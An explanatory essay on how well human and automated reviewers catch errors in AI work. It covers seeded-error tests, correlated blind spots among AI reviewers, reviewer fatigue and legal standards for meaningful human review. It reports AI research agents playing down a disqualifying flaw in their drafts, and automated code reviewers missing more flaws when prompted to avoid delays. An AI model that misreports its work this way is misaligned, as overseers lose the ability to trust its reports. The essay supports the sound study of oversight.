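This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Someone working on a live database might choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. Manual-approval sessions would then contain more serious harm even if both modes stopped the same share of bad actions. The sessions also came only from accounts that agreed to share their data, and the grading model may have made mistakes.

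The percentages also don't give the risk per session, because they count only flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 automatic ones. At Anthropic's rates, about six of the 10,000 manual sessions and seven of the 10,000 automatic ones would be seriously harmful, which reverses the ranking. Assigning the default mode to new users at random and counting harm across all their sessions would avoid both problems.

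### The case against full replacement

If two reviewers each miss 10 percent of errors, and their misses are independent, only 1 percent of errors get past both. If the second reviewer misses half of what the first missed, 5 percent get past both. Adding AI reviewers therefore helps much less when they share blind spots with one another or with the model whose work they check.

Several studies have found such overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), five models reviewed 150 code samples, and none of them found anything in 19 of those.

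Using a different model may reduce the overlap but not eliminate it. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in AI-written code, tutorials and scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a model from another company found 56.7 percent. The gain may come from the second model's ability rather than its independence, since the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model. Song couldn't verify some of the original review records.

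OpenAI's code reviewer and code writer are the same underlying model. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that when they gave the reviewer less computing time, its catch rate fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. They also accepted some missed bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many. A pull request may therefore still contain bugs even if the reviewer leaves no comments.

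In the broadest test of what AI reviewers miss, *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to general AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures.

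Pooling the systems' findings also creates work for people. The eleven systems Litvak lists made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, many presumably about the same points. Litvak didn't measure how many were wrong, so someone would have to sort through about 364 comments per paper to benefit from the higher catch rate. Stronger models have appeared since these tests, and the planted errors may not resemble the ones researchers make.

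The wording of an automated reviewer's instructions can change its verdict on identical work. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether pieces of code had security flaws. When the request mentioned that correctly identifying safe code prevents delays, the share of flaws the models caught in C and C++ code was about 25 percentage points lower than with a neutral request. A warning about security breaches barely changed that share. The wording changed how readily the models flagged code, with little effect on their ability to tell safe code from unsafe code. A company that tells its automated reviewer to keep work moving could miss many of the flaws the reviewer would otherwise catch.

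Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard found that AI judges were similarly sensitive when choosing the better of two pieces of code. On one task, distracting text in the instructions reduced a GPT-based judge's accuracy from 77.46 percent to 62.51 percent.

Anthropic doesn't recommend replacing human review entirely, and advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It says automatic mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the automated reviewer correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For example, a request to clean up a pull request doesn't clearly authorise overwriting its history. Users can judge this better than another model can, because they know what they meant by the request.

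## Making the remaining reviews count, and showing that they do

A person who reviews an AI system's work can stop errors, but can also reject sound work or rewrite it into something worse. As before, E is the error rate, C is the catch rate and F is the share of good outputs that the reviewer rejects. If catching an error saves L minutes, rejecting a good output wastes G minutes and a review takes T minutes, then

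net saving per output = E × C × L − (1 − E) × F × G − T

Suppose 2 percent of outputs are wrong, each caught error saves 600 minutes and each false rejection wastes ten. The reviewer spends a minute on each output and rejects 2 percent of the good ones. If they catch half the errors, review saves about 4.8 minutes per output. If they catch 13.6 percent, as the testers in Anthropic's seeded-error study did, it saves about 0.4 minutes. If only 1 percent of outputs were wrong, a reviewer who caught 13.6 percent of the errors would take more time than they saved.

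### When people make good drafts worse

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers professional tasks to do, either alone or with one of 13 language models. Experts graded the results out of 7. On tasks that required only analysis and writing, people without AI averaged 3.52. The models' unedited answers scored 0.51 points higher for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, and the best averaged over 6. People who worked with a model averaged about 4.35, however good the model was.

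They therefore improved on the weakest models' answers, which scored 3.3 to 3.7, but scored well below the strongest models' answers. A grade of 5 or more doubled their pay, so many people with the best models would have earned more by submitting the model's answer unedited.

Merali concludes that people actively degraded strong drafts. But some of them may never have had a strong draft, because Merali collected the models' unedited answers separately and participants may have written poorer prompts. In an earlier experiment with 300 professional translators, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) found that the quality of AI-assisted work did rise with better models, by 0.18 standard deviations per tenfold increase in computing power.

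### When people stop bad studies

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) report a much better result for human review in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*. They had AI agents carry out 280 social science studies, from choosing a question to drafting the paper. In the main comparison of 200 runs, half ran without interruption, and in the other half a principal investigator had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and publication. Critical failures, such as invented references or claims the data couldn't support, occurred in 72 percent of the uninterrupted runs and 16 percent of those with human approval.

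The second group also used fixed programs to prepare data and calculate results, while the first relied on code the AI wrote. A smaller experiment with 80 runs separated the two changes.

| Failed runs | With human approval | Without human approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed programs** | 4 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| **AI-written code** | 9 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Human approval cut the failure rate by 20 percentage points on average (95 percent interval about −1 to 41), and fixed programs cut it by 30 points (about 9 to 51). The evidence that fixed programs reduce failures is therefore stronger than the evidence that human approval does.

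The way Zhu and colleagues counted failures also favours human approval. They counted an investigator's refusal to publish a flawed study as a success, so an investigator who refused everything would have had no failures. In the main comparison, 35 percent of the runs with human approval had an unconvincing method, but only 16 percent counted as failures. If investigators stopped all the other flawed studies, they caught at least 54 percent of the total. How good that is depends on how many sound studies they also refused and how long they took, but Zhu and colleagues did not measure either.

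### Editing and refusing

The two experiments gave people different tasks. Merali's participants could change anything in a draft, but someone whose own work scores 3.5 has little to add to a draft that scores 6. Zhu and colleagues' investigators could refuse a study, and to do that they needed to recognise a serious flaw rather than write a better paper.

One of their cases shows how this can work. The AI agents proposed measuring the effect of a Chinese rural health insurance scheme on inflammation by comparing rural and urban residents. A standard statistical test showed that the two groups were already diverging before the scheme began, which ruled out the comparison. The agents played the problem down in early drafts, but the investigator had the test result and refused to approve publication.

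The AI system's familiarity with the material may also matter. Failures fell most for population registers from Qing-dynasty China, from 88 to 16 percent, and least for a modern survey of older Chinese adults, from 64 to 20 percent. Merali also measured average quality, whereas Zhu and colleagues counted critical failures. A reviewer could lower the average grade and still prevent the worst mistakes.

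These differences suggest that reviewers are more useful when they look for specified defects, have the evidence in front of them and can reject the output than when they try to improve everything. Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning the same experts to edit or veto the same outputs.

### Judging before seeing the answer

Reviewers could record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, since a visible answer influences which evidence people look at. In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI system's help. Those who had to enter a provisional finding before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The change therefore made them more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when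 they disagreed with the AI.

Entering a provisional finding did not make the radiologists take longer. They had to look at the X-ray anyway. But in other work, forming an independent judgement means doing the whole task, which would cancel all the time the AI saved. An organisation could still ask reviewers to do this for a small random sample of outputs.

A programmer can't record an answer in advance because they can't predict which command an agent will propose, but they can write down beforehand what the agent must not touch. Zhu and colleagues similarly made investigators approve the question and method before any results were available, so that an exciting result couldn't make a weak method look acceptable.

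Other designs force people to think before they accept an answer. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to choose ingredient swaps that would make meals healthier. Some had to make a first choice alone, some had to wait for the AI's suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. People in these groups accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw the AI's suggestion and explanation straight away. They also liked the system less, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work.

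Even a short pause can cause long delays in a busy queue. For the reviewer who takes five minutes per item and is busy 90 percent of the time, a question that adds 15 seconds to each review doubles the mean wait from 45 minutes to 90. People may also get used to a question that appears every time, so it is better to ask it only before rare and irreversible actions.

### A second reader

If either of two reviewers could reject an output and their mistakes were independent, reviewers who each catch 70 percent of errors would together catch 91 percent. But if each also wrongly rejects 10 percent of good outputs, together they would wrongly reject 19 percent. A third person can reduce these false rejections by settling disagreements.

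The most evidence on this arrangement comes from breast cancer screening. Paul Taylor and Henry Potts reviewed 17 studies in 2008 and found that a second reader, with a procedure for settling disagreements, raised the cancer detection rate by 2 to 15 percent and reduced the number of women called back for more tests. The gain is smaller than it would be if the two readers' misses were independent. If the first reader finds 80 percent of cancers and the second raises the total by 8 percent, the second finds only about a third of those that the first missed.

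Having two radiologists read each scan takes roughly twice the reading time, but hospitals may not need to do it for every scan. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, an AI system sent most scans to one radiologist and the highest-risk scans to two. Radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings than under standard double reading, yet found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. They also saw the AI's risk scores, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of choosing which scans get a second reader.

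Double reading also provides an estimate of how many errors both reviewers missed. If the first finds a errors, the second finds b, and m of these are the same, then

total errors ≈ a × b / m

Suppose the first reviewer finds 30 errors, the second finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The first reviewer found 18 of the second's 24, which suggests a catch rate of 75 percent. If 30 errors are 75 percent of the total, the total is about 40. The reviewers found 36 different errors between them, so about four remain. If some errors are hard for everybody to find, the two lists overlap too much and this method underestimates how many are missing. The reviewers must also work separately, because a second reviewer who knows that the first approved an output may look less carefully.

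### Shorter sessions

European aviation rules normally limit baggage screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray image review, followed by at least ten minutes of other work or rest. Daniela Buser and colleagues tested the limit at an international airport over four months. They let 22 screeners work for up to 60 minutes, while 19 others kept to 20. Detection stayed stable over the longer sessions when the workload was low or average. Under a heavy load, screeners sped up as the session went on and missed more threats.

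In a much larger trial, Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues changed the order in which second readers saw breast scans from about 1.2 million women, so that the two readers would not be tired for the same cases. The change did not significantly affect the number of cancers found. Long sessions may therefore matter less in some skilled work than the clock experiments suggest. Buser and colleagues recommend considering blocks of 30 or 40 minutes.

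Reviewers who work 20 minutes on and ten off spend a third of their time away from the queue. An organisation would need 50 percent more of them to maintain the same coverage, although they could do other work between blocks. The airport result suggests using short blocks mainly when the queue is busy, which is also when reviewers are hardest to spare.

### Outputs that are quicker to check

An AI system can make checking faster by linking each claim to its source or by supplying a test that anyone can run. In Lijo's model, halving the time needed to find an error also halves the number of errors that escape review. Of these remedies, only faster checking is meant to save review time.

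Reid and colleagues point out that a program can verify software and that software errors surface quickly, while legal work needs a qualified practitioner's assessment. A link to the relevant contract clause still saves that practitioner from searching for it.

Sources expose errors better than persuasive summaries do, but they take longer to read. Chenglei Si and colleagues asked 80 people to check factual claims using either retrieved passages or a language model's explanations. Those who read explanations were faster and about as accurate overall, but they relied on the model too much when it was wrong. Having the model argue both for and against each claim reduced this over-reliance, but people did no better than with the retrieved passages.

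Tests take time to write, so they save time overall only with repeated use. If a test takes two hours to write and saves two minutes per review, it takes 60 reviews to recover the time spent writing it. A link or test also covers only what somebody thought to include, so it won't reveal an omission.

### Fake threats in real luggage

Testing any of these remedies requires a way to tell whether reviewers catch more errors afterwards. Airports have long used a form of seeded error called threat image projection. Software inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener flags the bag, a message reveals the test, and the screener examines the original image. If the screener clears it, a message reports the miss. The system records the result either way.

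An organisation can do the same with AI outputs by changing a correct figure or adding a dangerous command and placing the altered version in the normal queue. It must make sure that the altered version never takes effect if a reviewer approves it, as Anthropic did by changing only the displayed text.

Reviewers should agree in advance to receive seeded errors, even if they don't know when the errors will come. In 2021, maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, banned contributions from the University of Minnesota after researchers there sent them deliberately flawed changes without warning. The researchers said they had made sure none of the flaws entered the kernel.

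Seeds can also improve the performance they measure, because they make errors more common. Suppose five of every 1,000 outputs are wrong. If the organisation adds 20 seeds, the reviewer sees an error about once in every 41 outputs instead of once in 200. The message after each miss also corrects a reviewer who believes that errors almost never happen. But in Becker and colleagues' search experiments, extra targets mostly helped people find similar targets. If the seeds do keep reviewers alert, the measured catch rate will hold only while the seeding continues.

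Seeded errors that are too easy to catch give false reassurance. If Beck and colleagues had planted only typing mistakes, they would have recorded a high catch rate and missed the checkers' weakness on errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules. Reviewers may also learn to recognise seeds by unrelated signs, such as an odd format.

Tests by people who try to get past the reviewer can reveal such gaps. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried fake weapons and explosives through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. These tests also covered body searches, so they don't measure how well screeners read X-rays, but they show how much harder threats can be to catch when somebody designs them to escape notice. For AI outputs, good seeded errors can come from real errors that reviewers approved and customers or auditors later found.

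### What 40 seeds can show

If a reviewer catches 12 of 40 seeds, the estimated catch rate is 30 percent. A simple way to calculate the uncertainty is to add two imaginary catches and two imaginary misses:

p = (caught + 2) / (seeds + 4)

95% interval = p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / (seeds + 4))

Here p is 14/44, and the interval runs from roughly 18 to 46 percent. If the reviewer catches 18 of 40 the next month, the rise from about 30 to 45 percent could easily be chance. To estimate a catch rate near 30 percent to within five percentage points, the organisation would need about 320 seeds, which would take 27 hours at five minutes per review. The organisation could spread the seeds over a team, but it would then learn the team's average and little about any one person.

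The catch rate also gives an estimate of escaped errors. Suppose the same reviewer correctly rejected 30 real outputs over that period. A catch rate of 30 percent implies that there were about 100 bad outputs in all, so about 70 escaped. The interval around that rate gives a range of about 35 to 137 escaped errors. These figures assume the seeds were as hard to spot as the real errors.

To measure false rejections as well, the organisation needs to include some outputs it knows to be good.

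### The Cigna claims

Without such measurements, a sign-off can hide the fact that almost no review took place. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system called PxDx at the American health insurer Cigna. The system checked whether the test or treatment on each claim was one that Cigna considered appropriate for the diagnosis. If it wasn't, a company doctor signed off on the denial, often in batches. According to the report, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 60,000 in a month.

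At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of work. A doctor who spent one minute on each of 60,000 claims would need 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. At that volume, reminders to be careful could not have made these reviews thorough.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and sped up payment for common, low-cost procedures by automatically approving claims with the right codes. Cigna also said it reviewed these claims after treatment, so nobody was denied care. A doctor may have little to add when a claim is denied only because two codes don't match. But ProPublica reported that many states require a doctor to examine a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

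A U.S. House committee asked Cigna for documents in May 2023, and patients filed a class action in California that July. In 2025, a federal judge allowed part of the case to proceed. A 2024 California law lets only a licensed clinician deny care as medically unnecessary and requires the clinician to consider the patient's own circumstances.

### What the law accepts as review

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article names automation bias as a tendency overseers must be able to remain aware of, but it sets no limit on how often that bias may affect their decisions. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the article normally requires a form of double reading, in which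 two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It has exceptions for some contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. A token human signature doesn't exempt a decision. Under European regulators' guidance, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held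 that human involvement in Uber's deactivation of some drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic. That year, the EU's Court of Justice also held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, lets a person who receives an adverse decision ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and must not default to the system's output. Companies must provide this review only to the extent that it is commercially reasonable. The review is asynchronous because it happens after the decision.

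The other test determines whether the law covers a decision. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the rules that Colorado's attorney general adopted in November 2026. If an employer sees an AI system's score or ranking before or while deciding, the state presumes that it influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this by showing that the person deciding examined substantial other information and had the necessary time, authority and expertise. A hiring manager who just takes the top name from a ranked list can't show this, but one who also reads work samples and interviews candidates probably can.

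California has its own rules from the same date. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), human involvement counts there if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it alongside other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

| Test | Authority | Other evidence | Training or expertise | Enough time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Not named | Yes | Not named |
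| Guidance on GDPR Article 22 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| California's human involvement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Colorado's meaningful human review, in the statute | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Colorado's rebuttal of influence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A review like the 1.2-second ones reported at Cigna would fail the time requirement in Colorado's rebuttal test, and probably the requirement on other evidence. But none of these tests requires a company to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. They describe conditions that make a good review possible, and a reviewer can meet all of them and still miss most errors. Planting known errors would give a company stronger evidence that its reviewers notice mistakes, though it would still have to prove that the reviews met the tests' conditions.

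Colorado also counts decisions that departed from the AI's output as evidence of independence. Such decisions show that the employer can disagree, but counting them could reward disagreement for its own sake. A manager who overruled a few recommendations at random would produce the same record without catching more errors.

Real review under these rules could take considerable time. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), includes an example in which an employer uses AI to choose ten interviewees from 87 applicants. Reading each application independently, at ten minutes apiece, would take 14.5 hours. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected that parts of a later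 draft were unworkable and that the state had published no estimate of the cost.

According to Staney, the adopted rules are not yet final. A court order in a case brought by the AI company xAI has also suspended enforcement until two weeks after the judge issues a decision.

### Who takes the blame

Critics argue that a duty to have a human reviewer can protect a company more than the public. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a reviewer a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. The driver, who police said had been streaming a television show, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

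In 2022, Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. McClune (2026) argues in *AI’s human in the loop means you* that workplaces penalise people for overriding the system, even though the EU requires that somebody be able to do so.

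One reply is that these laws mostly place their duties on organisations. The AI Act makes providers and users of high-risk systems responsible for workable oversight, and Colorado makes the employer prove that its review was real. This shifts the legal burden, but a manager can still discipline a reviewer who misses an error. Green's proposal goes further by requiring an agency to justify its use of an algorithm and show that people can oversee it before relying on them to do so. If reviewers then caught 12 of 40 seeds, the agency would have to improve the process or stop counting it as a safeguard.

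Human review can also have value beyond the errors it catches at the approval step. Someone who loses a job or an insurance claim can give a reviewer facts that the system never had. Colorado's rules support this by barring AI from assisting in a review that a person requests, so the reviewer has to look at the case afresh. But these reviews help only people who request them, and ProPublica reported that Cigna expected about 5 percent of people to appeal a PxDx denial.
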